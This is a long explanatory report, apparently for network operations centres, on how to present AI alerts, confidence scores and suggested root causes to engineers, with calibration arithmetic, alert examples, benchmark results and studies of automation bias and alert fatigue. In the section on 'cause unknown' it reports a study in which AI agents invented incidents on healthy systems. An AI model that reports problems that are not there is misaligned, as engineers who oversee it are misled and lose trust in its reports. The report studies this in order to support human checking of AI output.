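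Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and later favoured checking only the answers that mattered most, such as borderline fails and unusual responses. They then designed paper versions of a better interface.

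Three of the four groups asked for confidence scores, and three wanted the screen to highlight the parts of an answer that had decided the grade. One group asked for written explanations and one for figures on the AI's accuracy. All four added ways to sort or group the answers so they could concentrate on a subset. One participant would have started "where they need me most", with the grades in which the AI had least confidence.

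Two groups deliberately provided only a button to finish the task, and none to accept or reject each grade, because deciding on every item drew them back into grading. A NOC can do the same for routine AI actions that engineers review in batches, but a change that could cut off customers needs a separate decision.

These requests came from a small group doing work without the time pressure of an outage. Faas and colleagues did not test whether the requested features help people catch more errors. Sorting by confidence could lead people to catch fewer, because wrong answers that the AI gives with high confidence would appear last.

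### What a confidence figure means

Suppliers also promote confidence scores. *The Agentic Network* (Kinney, 2026) reports that Cisco counts them, along with human validation, among the grounds for trusting autonomous operations. But a bare "91%" on an alert could be the chance that a fault exists, that the suggested cause is correct or that the proposed repair will work. These can differ widely, since an AI may assign a high probability to a cell dropping calls but a low one to any particular cause. Each figure therefore needs a label such as "chance that this cause is correct".

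Words that express confidence are unclear unless the operator defines them. One engineer may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%, without either noticing the difference. A percentage avoids that problem but looks exact even when it rests on a handful of cases. A count of past results, such as "engineers confirmed 68 of the last 96 causes at this confidence level", is more informative than "71%" because it also shows the amount of evidence.

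Language models complicate this because they can end a diagnosis with "confidence: 95%" without any record of how often they were right before. Developers can also calculate a figure from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, or run the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. Agreement measures only consistency, so if every run reads the same out-of-date network map, all ten can identify the wrong cable. The operator has to compare the figures from any of these methods with the faults actually found in the network.

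That comparison tests calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

When a model gives causes with 80% confidence, 80% of them should prove correct. The invented figures below show a model that fails this test.

| Stated confidence | Suggestions | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 108 | 54% | 1 point |
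| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |

Weighting each gap by its share of the suggestions gives the expected calibration error, here 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.7 percentage points. The error in the bottom row is the most harmful, because an engineer who trusts the 95% expects 25 wrong causes in 500 and gets 100, all in the group that seems to need the least checking. The simplest fix is to display the observed accuracy, so that the alert shows 80%.

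A few weeks of data may not be enough to detect such a gap. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 suggestions at 95% confidence, there is about an 8% chance that 17 or fewer will be right. The records can also overstate the model's accuracy, because if engineers copy a suggested cause into the ticket without checking it, the comparison counts it as correct. Operators should use only tickets in which a repair crew or an independent measurement confirmed the cause, and repeat the comparison after every model update.

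A confidence figure can be well calibrated without being useful. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every cause and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help an engineer decide which alert to check first.

### Graded alerts

An operator can grade alerts by confidence instead of printing a number on each one. A yes-or-no alert appears whenever the model's score passes a single threshold. A graded alert, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, has two or more levels based on how likely a real fault is.

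Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts a day and 30 of them are real. With yes-or-no alerts, the engineer knows only that each has a 30% chance of being real. Suppose instead that the operator splits them into 25 "probable" alerts, of which 20 are real, and 75 "possible" ones, of which 10 are real. An engineer who opens the probable group first finds two-thirds of the faults with a quarter of the checks.

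About 87% of the other 75 alerts are false, and an engineer who learns this may stop opening them and miss ten real faults a day. Raising the limit of a yes-or-no detector until only the probable alerts remained would miss the same ten, so the grades do no worse as long as someone reviews the lower group at a fixed time. The benefit depends on how engineers react to the two grades, which can't be calculated from these figures, so an operator should try the grades with its own staff and count the faults found in each group.

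An alert also has to show likelihood separately from severity. A 20% chance of an outage for 50,000 customers deserves attention before a 90% chance of one for 100, since the expected number of customers affected is 10,000 in the first case and 90 in the second. The standard record has a severity field but no confidence field, so a supplier may lower the severity when the model's confidence is low. If that happens, the engineer can't tell a low-confidence report of a large outage from a high-confidence report of a small fault.

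### A poor alert and a better one

Suppose an AI function changes one cell's threshold for handover (a phone's move to the next cell), and calls soon begin to drop. The engineer on shift sees this:

> WARNING: Anomaly detected on cell 4417-2. Score 0.91. Possible handover problem. Please investigate.

A better alert would open with three lines:

> MAJOR: Cell 4417-2 is dropping 3.1% of calls (limit 2%, normally 0.5%).  
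> Probable cause: the AI's change to the handover threshold at 14:10 (about 70% likely).  
> Decide by 14:50: restore the old threshold, pass the problem to a radio specialist, or do nothing.

A click would show the rest:

> - Evidence: the rise began at 14:15 and affects only calls moving to cell 4418-1. There are no equipment alarms. (Link to counters)
> - Evidence against: a football match nearby has raised traffic by 40%.
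> - Basis for 70%: engineers confirmed 68 of the last 96 causes given at this confidence level.
> - Data: the newest measurement is from 14:30, and all neighbouring cells are reporting.
> - Model: handover tuner 5.2, in service since 3 October.
> - AI actions: the AI made one change at 14:10 and will not change this cell again until someone responds.
> - Deadline: the crowd will start leaving at about 14:55, which will cause many more handovers.
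> - If you do nothing: the new threshold stays and about 3 calls in 100 keep dropping. If no one responds by 14:50, the alert goes to a radio specialist.

The first line replaces "anomaly" with a measurement, its limit and its normal value, so the engineer can judge how bad the problem is without opening another screen. It also raises the severity from warning to major, because severity should reflect the effect on callers rather than the AI's confidence.

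The alert no longer shows the score of 0.91, which measured how unusual the cell's behaviour was, because an engineer could easily have read it as a 91% chance of a handover problem. The 70% refers to one stated cause, and the alert includes the record behind it. The alert also gives the exact change and its time, so the engineer can check the claim against a graph in seconds. It mentions the football match because extra traffic can also cause dropped calls, and listing only supporting evidence would make the AI's case look stronger than it is.

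The revised alert replaces "Please investigate" with three possible responses and a deadline, and gives the reason for the deadline. The pause on further AI changes protects the engineer's decision, since the AI could otherwise overwrite the restored threshold a few minutes later. Data age and model version can go in the second layer because they seldom affect the engineer's choice. However, if the newest measurement were an hour old, its age should appear on the first line.

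### Detail against reading time

The poor alert has 13 words, the three opening lines have about 40, and the second layer has about 120. At four words a second, they take roughly 3, 10 and 30 seconds to read. With 30 alerts an hour, an engineer would spend about three and a half more minutes per hour reading the three opening lines than reading the poor alert. Reading the second layer every time would add another 15 minutes.

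The comparison should include the time an engineer spends looking things up. If gathering the second layer's facts by hand takes four minutes, displaying them saves time even when only one reader in eight needs them. Putting them behind a click is better still, because the other seven can skip them. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) specified a similar arrangement for power-plant alarms, in which operators first see the effect on the plant and its major systems, then open lower levels to find the cause. EPRI expected this to improve performance significantly, but that was a design judgement, not a measured result.

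There is little published guidance on how to word an alert. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) survey of alarm systems, an alarm should identify the problem, indicate its severity and guide the operator toward corrective action. The survey also noted that researchers had done little work on what the message should contain.

When 200 alerts arrive in ten minutes, an engineer has three seconds for each, enough to read one line of about a dozen words. The first line therefore has to make sense on its own and name the affected equipment and the effect on customers. Engineers can't keep up that rate for long, however the alerts are worded, so operators also have to limit how many alerts reach one person.

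## How to present a suggested root cause

An AI function can attach a suggested cause to an incident before any engineer opens it. Deciding whether to believe the suggestion can be as hard as finding the cause, because a wrong suggestion often comes with as much detail as a correct one. The best way to display the suggestion depends partly on how the software arrived at it, since each method makes different mistakes.

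### How software arrives at a cause

The oldest method applies hand-written rules to the network's topology, the map of which equipment depends on which. When a severed cable isolates forty base stations, the software works roughly like this:

1. It places each alarm on the map.
2. It checks whether anything that the affected equipment depends on has also raised an alarm. A silent base station depends on a router, and the router depends on a fibre.
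3. It suggests the component furthest down this chain whose failure would explain all the alarms.

An engineer can follow every step of a rule-based diagnosis, and the same alarms always lead to the same answer. But if a technician moved a circuit last month and nobody updated the map, the rules will point to the old cable. Nokia's vendor paper *AI operations for IP and data center networking* adds that rules written for one network may not suit another, that they multiply as the network grows, and that they often raise false alerts. In Nokia's alternative, engineers tag each closed incident with its cause and repair. The software then measures how similar a new incident is to the tagged ones and bases its recommendation on them. This helps little with a kind of fault that nobody has tagged.

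Statistical methods rank components by how unusual their measurements are. A simple score is z = |x − μ| / σ, where x is the current value, μ its normal average and σ its normal spread. If a link usually drops 10 packets a minute, with a spread of 2, and now drops 40, its score is 15. However, a component affected by a fault can look more unusual than the one that caused it. For example, a damaged fibre may lose only a little light while the router behind it drops thousands of packets.

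Causal methods try to correct for this by asking which component changed in a way that its inputs do not explain. In notation, component i is a suspect if this probability differs before and during the fault:

P(xᵢ | inputs of i)

*Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures* (2025) describes methods that trace changes back through a known map of what influences what. If a router drops packets because of a bad fibre, the router is still responding normally to its input, so such a method moves on to the fibre. The paper also describes methods that test for changed relationships without such a map. Its own method assumes a single root cause.

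Short incidents may not supply enough data for causal methods. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) tested four of them on software failures, with about 30 readings per measurement. All four did worse than simply ranking components by largest anomaly. With one reading a minute, a fault that spreads in seconds seems to appear everywhere at once, which defeats methods that rely on what changed first. The simple ranking placed the faulty component in its top three in 64.3% of cases when the researchers specified which type of measurement to examine, but in only 14.3% when they did not.

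An AI agent investigates in rounds. It guesses a cause from the alert, queries a log store or sends a command to a router, reads the result and chooses the next query, repeating this until it commits to a cause. Cisco's agent follows written procedures so that it relies less on the language model, but other agents choose every step themselves. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 agent runs on faults in a test system made of many small software services. The most accurate agents averaged between 31 and 54 rounds. For one of these agents, the paper also classified the mistakes in 154 runs that ended in a wrong answer, and a single run could contain several mistakes.

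| Mistake in the failed runs | With Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Confused the two sides of a connection | 86% | 62% |
| Never tested the claimed link between two components | 54% | 68% |
| Trusted the loudest anomaly over a quieter cause | 42% | 33% |
| Read silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Kept an early guess despite later conflicting evidence | 28% | 35% |

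Missing data can mislead all of these methods. If the optical system stops reporting, topology rules never receive the loss-of-light alarm and may identify the router above the fibre as the cause. A statistical ranking can't score a component that sends no measurements, so it omits that component even if it caused the fault. An agent may query the fibre, get an empty result and conclude that nothing is wrong.

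Two simultaneous faults are just as hard to diagnose. Topology rules may identify a healthy component as the cause because both sets of alarms depend on it. A ranking puts the larger anomaly first, and the smaller fault can be mistaken for one of its effects. An agent may stop investigating as soon as it finds one cause that fits.

A fault can also leave traces that confuse the diagnosis of the next one. Gopal and Krishnan removed an instruction for their software to prefer the earliest anomaly, and fully correct answers rose from 11 to 19 out of 78 cases. They suspect that the earliest anomalies were often left over from the preceding fault, but they ran the comparison only once and did not test that explanation. Engineers who treat the first alarm as the cause could make the same error when faults occur close together.

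### How often the suggestion is right

Accuracy figures depend heavily on what the AI has to name. In OpenRCA, a public test built from 335 real software failures, the AI must give some combination of the component, the reason and the start time to within a minute. An answer counts only if every requested item is right. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the best model originally solved about 11% of the cases.

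Later results are higher. Using GPT-5.2 on OpenRCA's Telecom cases, Gopal and Krishnan measured 29% for the benchmark's own agent and 35% for their system. Adding hand-written rules for telling faults apart raised their system to 57%. They based the rules partly on incidents in the test set, but the gain remained statistically significant when they excluded those incidents. Despite its name, the Telecom set contains failures of software services, not of cables or radio sites. LLM Stats, a tracker site, lists a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9% on OpenRCA.

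*ITBench* (Jha et al.), which tests AI agents on IT operations, originally found that agents resolved 11.4% of incidents in online services. *ITBench-AA*, a version Artificial Analysis launched with IBM in May 2026, tests whether models can identify the components responsible for failures in server clusters. Leading models all scored below 50%. According to ConfigDeck, a secondary source, a model must find every true cause to earn credit. Tokenfeed, also a secondary source, put Claude Opus 4.7 first at 47%. These scores are from the launch and do not cover newer models.

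TeleLogs is closer to a NOC's work because it uses 5G measurements. In *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (2025), the model picks one cause from a numbered list and is marked right or wrong. A sample question in *TeleResilienceBench* (2026) offers eight possible reasons why data speeds fell below 600 Mbps on some stretches of road, so random guessing would score 12.5%. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports that structured reasoning improved accuracy on TeleLogs and on another 5G dataset, TelecomTS. But picking from a list is easier than diagnosing a live fault, whose cause may not be on any list.

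The best evidence from live use comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. *KRCA* (2026) compares the diagnoses from the company's system for 483 incidents with the engineers' later analysis.

| Test | What the AI has to get right | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, Telecom cases | Every requested item: component, reason, start time | 35%, or 57% with hand-written rules | Gopal and Krishnan |
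| ITBench-AA | All the responsible components | 47% | Tokenfeed |
| Lu and colleagues' test system | One responsible software service | 43% to 90%, depending on agent and model | Lu and colleagues |
| Live incidents at Kuaishou | Service and type of failure | 82% | *KRCA* |

A product quoted at 90% accuracy for naming a component may be worse than one quoted at 47% for a complete answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) warns that oversimplified tests may also overstate accuracy. In Lu and colleagues' study, one agent's accuracy was 89.5% when the fault was two steps from the symptom and 57.1% when it was five steps away. A different agent, using the stronger Claude model, showed no such decline. An operator should therefore ask for results on incidents as complicated as its own.

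### A correct component with a wrong explanation

Lu and colleagues also asked each agent to describe how the fault had spread from one service to the next. They scored these links from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and invented ones. Even in runs that named the right service, no agent averaged more than 0.67. They cite a similar gap in OpenRCA 2.0, where agents identified a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path to it only 61.5% of the time.

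The explanation matters because it determines the repair. Router 12 could be dropping packets because of a faulty card or a bad configuration, and a new card won't fix the configuration. Restored service isn't enough to confirm a cause in the ticket, because a repair can succeed even when the diagnosis is wrong. In *SREGym* (2026), a test in which agents repair live systems, repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one.

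The display should separate three claims: which component failed, what went wrong with it, and how that produced the symptoms. It should also mark whether the AI tested each link in this chain or only assumed it. *ARGUS* (2026), a diagnosis agent that posts its findings in the team's chat, is a useful model. Its message gives the cause with a confidence label, the evidence with its sources, and a section on how much of the available evidence the agent covered. That section can show an engineer, for example, that the agent had no optical data.

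The length of an investigation is no reason to trust it. In Lu and colleagues' study, failed runs took more rounds than successful ones. On ITBench-AA, according to Tokenfeed, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Displaying a line such as "84 checks completed" would reassure engineers without good reason.

### Automation bias and anchoring

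Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the lack of one, despite other available evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, such as sending a generator to a site with working power because the AI suggested a power cut, and errors of omission, such as ignoring customers' complaints because the AI shows no incident. Engineers acquire both habits more easily when the AI is usually right.

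Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a first idea when later evidence should change it. It can happen without AI, as in Cloudflare's 2025 outage, when engineers began with a storage service that turned out to be affected by the fault rather than causing it. But when an AI suggestion arrives with the alert, it is likely to become the first idea. An engineer who reads "power cut" may open the power screens, find a real mains alarm at one site and stop looking, without checking anything that could prove the suggestion wrong.

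Automation bias comes from trust in the source, while anchoring comes from the order in which ideas arrive, so a design that reduces one may not reduce the other. Showing engineers the AI's error record may reduce their trust in it, but they still see its suggestion first. Asking for their own view before showing the suggestion changes the order, but they may then anchor on their own guess. The AI can have a similar problem, like the agents that kept an early guess. An engineer who reads such an agent's report takes on its first guess along with the evidence it collected while pursuing that guess.

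Automation can also remove the steps at which an engineer might have noticed a mistake. *DrP* (2025) describes a Meta system that investigates alerts automatically. In three simulated cases, it cut the on-call engineer's steps from between 4 and 20 to one, which was reading the result. This saves a lot of time, but the engineer no longer sees any of the evidence before reaching the answer.

### Experiments with wrong AI advice

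No published controlled experiment appears to have given network or on-call engineers wrong AI diagnoses and counted how many they accepted. The nearest studies had other aims. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) followed eight on-call engineers through two eight-week phases, and in one phase an AI agent was active on every incident. The engineers were told that they remained the decision-makers. The study covered one team and focused on keeping written procedures up to date. ARGUS's developers tested ten injected faults and interviewed six on-call engineers about how useful and convenient the agent was. Such interviews can't reveal errors that the engineers never noticed.

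Experiments with other groups are more informative about wrong advice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of AI help, and the analysis focused on claims the AI was relatively unsure about. When the AI's verdict was correct, showing people only the evidence it had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, evidence alone made no significant difference (64.0% against 61.5%). No other form of help did both. The forms that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they had no overall benefit.

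Explanations can mislead even specialists. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) asked 44 cardiology trainees and specialists to diagnose 20 ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A simulated AI gave them diagnoses, 70% of which were correct, and written explanations, 40% of which were wrong or not fully relevant. The doctors did not rate the wrong explanations significantly lower than the correct ones. Doctors who rated the explanations highly tended to change their diagnoses more often after seeing the AI's advice. Trainees gave higher ratings than specialists and finished with more trust in the AI. The paper also cites earlier studies in which explanations increased automation bias or made people more confident in their own decisions without good reason.

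In the same experiment, 21 doctors recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and 23 saw the AI's first. The order affected how accurate the doctors were with the AI's help, though Cabitza and colleagues say this effect needs further study. Trust in the AI rose significantly among doctors who answered first, but the two groups' final levels of trust did not differ significantly. Asking for a human view first therefore does not make people distrust the AI, but an operator should not assume that it improves accuracy.

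Showing a second answer also has limited benefits. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on questions where it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point improvement where it was wrong was not statistically significant.

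However, people don't always follow bad advice. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some. They gained more accuracy from correct recommendations than they lost from incorrect ones. Hiding every suggestion from engineers would therefore probably do more harm than good. None of these experiments reproduces an outage, in which an engineer works under time pressure and checking a suggestion can delay the repair.

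### Comparing the designs

The times below are rough estimates for an engineer who already has the incident open. They do not come from a trial.

| Design | Extra time | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggested cause | None | The fastest start when it is right | It becomes the anchor |
| Two or three ranked causes | 5–10 seconds | A reminder that other causes are possible | All of them may be wrong |
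| Evidence against each cause | 5–10 seconds | A specific reason to doubt | The AI may not have looked for it |
| A quick test that could refute the cause | 1–3 minutes by hand | A check that does not rely on the AI's reasoning | It may rule out one cause without finding another |
| "Cause unknown" | Seconds to read, then a full manual diagnosis | No false lead | An AI that uses it too often is no help |
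| The engineer's view first | 20–60 seconds | An opinion the AI has not influenced | The engineer may anchor on it |

A list of possible causes is more likely to include the right one than a single suggestion is. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, a single run identified the right service in 43.5% of 400 incidents, and at least one of five runs did in 62.3%. But the engineer still has to choose from the list, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that people gain little from alternatives when the AI is wrong. Two or three causes are enough, and each should have a different consequence that an engineer can check.

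Making the AI look for evidence against its own answer also helps. When Lu and colleagues added instructions and tools that made agents question their conclusions, accuracy rose in all 14 configurations, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, but the agents' tendency to confuse the two sides of a connection did not fall. *JustDiag!* (2026) presents a system that displays evidence, alternatives and uncertainty, but warns that too much trust could still let wrong diagnoses through.

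A quick test of the suggested cause is most useful when it uses data the AI did not consult. The test should be harmless to run, and its result should depend on whether the cause is correct. Software can run many such tests before the engineer opens the incident, so checking takes only seconds. The software should display the actual reading, not just "passed".

The AI must be able to answer "cause unknown". *Causely* (2026), a company's study of its own product, found that agents invented incidents when the system was healthy. Access to the product, which supplies agents with information about causes, eliminated this behaviour in one agent and halved it in another. In a NOC, the AI should answer "cause unknown" when important data is missing or no cause clearly fits the evidence. The display should also list what the AI has ruled out, so that the engineer has a starting point.

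Asking engineers for their view before showing the AI's suggested cause is the hardest design to justify for every incident. It interrupts them when they are busiest, and engineers who are asked twenty times a shift will probably type anything to get past the question. A less disruptive version shows the symptoms and evidence first and puts the AI's suggested cause one click away. This resembles the evidence-only display that worked for fact-checkers. Operators could ask for the engineer's view first only in training and in unusual incidents where a wrong repair would be expensive.

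### When a check is worth the delay

All these designs add steps, and customers have no service while the engineer reads and checks. At Kuaishou, engineers took about 52 minutes on average to find a cause before the company introduced its AI system. A fast suggestion can save much of that time, but the extra steps reduce the saving.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that the suggestion is wrong, d the chance that the check exposes a wrong suggestion, L the minutes lost by acting on a wrong cause and c the minutes the check takes. The check saves time on average if

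q × d × L > c

Suppose that 18% of suggestions are wrong, as at Kuaishou, and that a two-minute check catches 90% of those. If a wrong cause sends a crew on a 60-minute detour, the check saves an average of 0.18 × 0.9 × 60 = 9.7 minutes, before subtracting the two minutes it takes. It saves time overall if a wrong cause would waste more than about 12 minutes. If an engineer can try the repair and undo it in three minutes, trying it is faster than checking first, provided that a wrong attempt can't make the outage worse.

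The check also doesn't have to delay the response. A crew can start driving while the engineer runs the test, as long as the NOC can redirect the crew. In a large outage, one engineer can act on the suggestion while another tries to disprove it.

### A wrong suggestion and a two-minute check

In this invented incident, a storm cuts mains power to six of forty base stations at 02:05. They report the failure and continue on batteries. At 02:10 the data feed from the optical equipment stops. At 02:14 a falling tree breaks the fibre that serves all forty sites, and they go silent. Two minutes later the engineer sees this:

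> 40 base stations have been silent since 02:14. The cause is not confirmed.
>
> 1. **District power failure (about 80% likely)**
>    - Evidence for: storm, power company's outage map, mains alarms from 6 sites
>    - Proposed action: send generators
> 2. **Break in the shared fibre (about 15% likely)**
>    - Evidence for: all 40 sites use it
>    - Evidence against: no loss-of-light alarm, but no optical data has arrived since 02:10
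>
> Checking the last power readings from five sites that sent no mains alarm takes two minutes. Normal mains power would count strongly against cause 1.

All the evidence for the suggested power failure is true, but the engineer opens the five readings and finds that mains power was normal at every site until it went silent. The sites also went silent within two seconds of each other. In a power failure, they would have switched to batteries, stayed on the air for hours, and then dropped out at different times.

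Suppose that five normal readings would appear in only 2% of outages caused by a power failure and in 95% of those with another cause. The chance that power is to blame falls from 80% to

(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 8%

By contrast, the engineer would learn almost nothing from looking up the storm warning again, because storms bring down both power lines and trees. If the warning is equally likely under either cause, the figure stays at 80%.

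The engineer calls a transmission specialist, who logs in to the optical receivers directly and finds no light at either end. A test pulse shows a break about 15 km away. A splicing crew leaves at 02:25. Without the test, generator crews would have reached the sites at about 03:20 and found that most of them had working power, and the splicing crew would have left an hour later.

The other six sites really have lost power. Their batteries will last until about 06:00, so the engineer sends generators there as well and opens a separate incident. In the outage ticket, the engineer records the broken fibre as the cause, marks the AI's first suggestion as wrong and notes that the optical feed had stopped four minutes before the sites went silent.

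## How too many alerts lead to missed failures

The engineer on the night of the storm could spend two minutes on a power check because little else was happening. On a busier night, the same incident might have waited behind thirty other alerts. The software detected the fault and raised an alert, so this would not have been a miss, but the customers would still have been without service.

Too many alerts lead operators to miss failures for at least three separate reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. People tend to call all of these problems alert fatigue.

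| Cause | What happens to a real alert | Sign in the logs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust after false alarms | The engineer sees it and assumes it is false | Engineers close alerts within seconds | Fewer false alerts |
| Lack of time | It waits behind other alerts | Engineers open alerts late or never | Fewer alerts or more engineers |
| Interruption of other work | The engineer dismisses it to finish a task, or answers it and loses track of the task | Dismissals during other work, half-finished tickets | Better timing |

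Adding a second engineer shortens the queue but does not restore trust in a detector that is usually wrong. If an operator replaces false alerts with the same number of real but minor ones, trust may recover, but the engineer stays just as busy. Removing false alerts helps with all three causes, so it is usually the best first step.

### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

Suppose a detector runs 10,000 checks a day and 10 of them coincide with a real fault. It detects 95% of real faults and raises a false alert on 5% of the healthy checks. On average, it raises 9.5 correct alerts and 499.5 false ones a day, so only 1.9% of its alerts are correct.

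In general, if p is the share of checks with a real fault, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

A supplier could truthfully call this detector 95% accurate. An engineer who therefore expects 95 of every 100 alerts to be real is ignoring how rare the event is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

A detector that caught every fault would raise precision, the share of alerts that are real, only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about half and leave about 10 false alerts a day. Operators should ask suppliers for the false-alarm rate on healthy equipment and the number of checks per day. The number of checks matters because checking 10,000 links every five minutes makes 2.88 million checks a day, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,900 false alerts daily.

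However, a stricter threshold can also miss more real faults. If it lowered detection from 95% to 80%, the detector in the example would miss two faults a day instead of one every two days. Designers usually prefer false alarms to missed faults. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the high number of false alarms in safety-related workplaces to this "fail-safe approach" of setting thresholds very low to avoid missing anything critical.

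Precision can be far lower than in this example. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied the security operations centre of a US supercomputing facility, where a team of nine watches the network for attackers. In about 19 months, the network monitoring tool raised 14.4 million alerts. Only 1,114 of them (about 0.01%) related to successful attacks.

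Many of the other alerts were not errors. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, which are correct alerts about something the organisation accepts. Security analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. Planned works cause the same problem in a NOC. A more accurate detector would still raise those alerts, because the equipment really is disconnected.

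### Learned distrust after false alarms

Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and some laboratory experiments support it. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. As the researchers made the display more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied with it less.

According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some driving-simulator studies found that more false alarms reduced compliance with warnings, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one of the paper's own experiments, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

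In field data from air traffic control, controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. The alerts came from five control centres, and 47% were false.

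The controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, probably because they could already see the conflict on radar. NOC engineers rarely have such a view because nobody can watch thousands of links at once, so the result probably applies best to faults that an engineer can confirm on another screen within seconds. A precision of about 50% is also much higher than some systems achieve. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, experts classified 313 of the 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in a West African air traffic system as false, so staff would have seen a real alert about once every six months.

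In *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) used video of ordinary shifts at a children's hospital to measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms (the term hospitals and process plants use for alerts). Nurses responded more slowly when the patient's monitor had, in the previous two hours, produced more alarms that needed no action.

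A later video study led by Bonafide did not find this effect. *These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the study covered 551 hours, 38 nurses and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 needed action. *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (Healio, 2017) reports that unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. The nurses seemed to judge how serious each alarm was. They responded to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms.

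In the later study, nurses' response time also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. At that rate, it would triple over eight hours. This looks more like tiredness than distrust, and a more accurate detector would not fix it. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that long-term exposure to unnecessary alarms may matter more than recent exposure.

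*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1.27 million reminders about vaccines, tests and other recommended care that 112 primary-care clinicians received. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no significant difference to acceptance.

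Clinicians also tended to repeat their first response to a reminder. They overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Ancker and colleagues found no general decline in response to new reminders over the following months, but they had only six to test. They also did not check which overrides were mistakes, so their figures do not measure how often clinicians missed something important.

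Engineers would probably respond similarly to hourly alerts about the same weak splice. After dismissing the first, an engineer would be unlikely to take the later ones seriously, even if the splice was getting worse. A repeat alert is easier to take seriously if its first line shows what has changed since the last one.

### Lack of time and the queue of alerts

An engineer who trusts every alert can still reach one too late. Suppose one engineer needs four minutes per alert on average and can therefore handle 15 an hour. The simplest queueing model, known as M/M/1, assumes random arrivals, random handling times and one person doing the work. If λ is the number of alerts that arrive per hour and μ the number the engineer can handle, the average wait before the engineer opens an alert is

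W = λ / (μ × (μ − λ)) hours

| Alerts per hour | Share of the engineer's time in use | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 3 minutes | 0.3 |
| 10 | 67% | 8 minutes | 1.3 |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 3.2 |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes | 13 |
| 15 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

If an AI function raises the load from 12 alerts an hour to 14, alerts wait an average of 40 minutes longer, including those from other systems. This happens because the engineer's spare time for catching up after a burst falls from 12 minutes an hour to four. A function that adds only two alerts an hour may still look harmless in a trial.

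The detector with the 5% false-alarm rate would overwhelm this engineer on its own. It raises about 21 alerts an hour, and checking a day's alerts would take 34 hours and find nine or ten faults.

The model leaves out a lot:

- It treats alerts as independent, but one network fault can trigger dozens. Bursts make the waits longer.
- It lets handling times vary widely around the average. If every alert took exactly four minutes, the waits at 12 and 14 an hour would halve to 8 and 28 minutes.
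- It gives the engineer no other work, such as phone calls or handovers.
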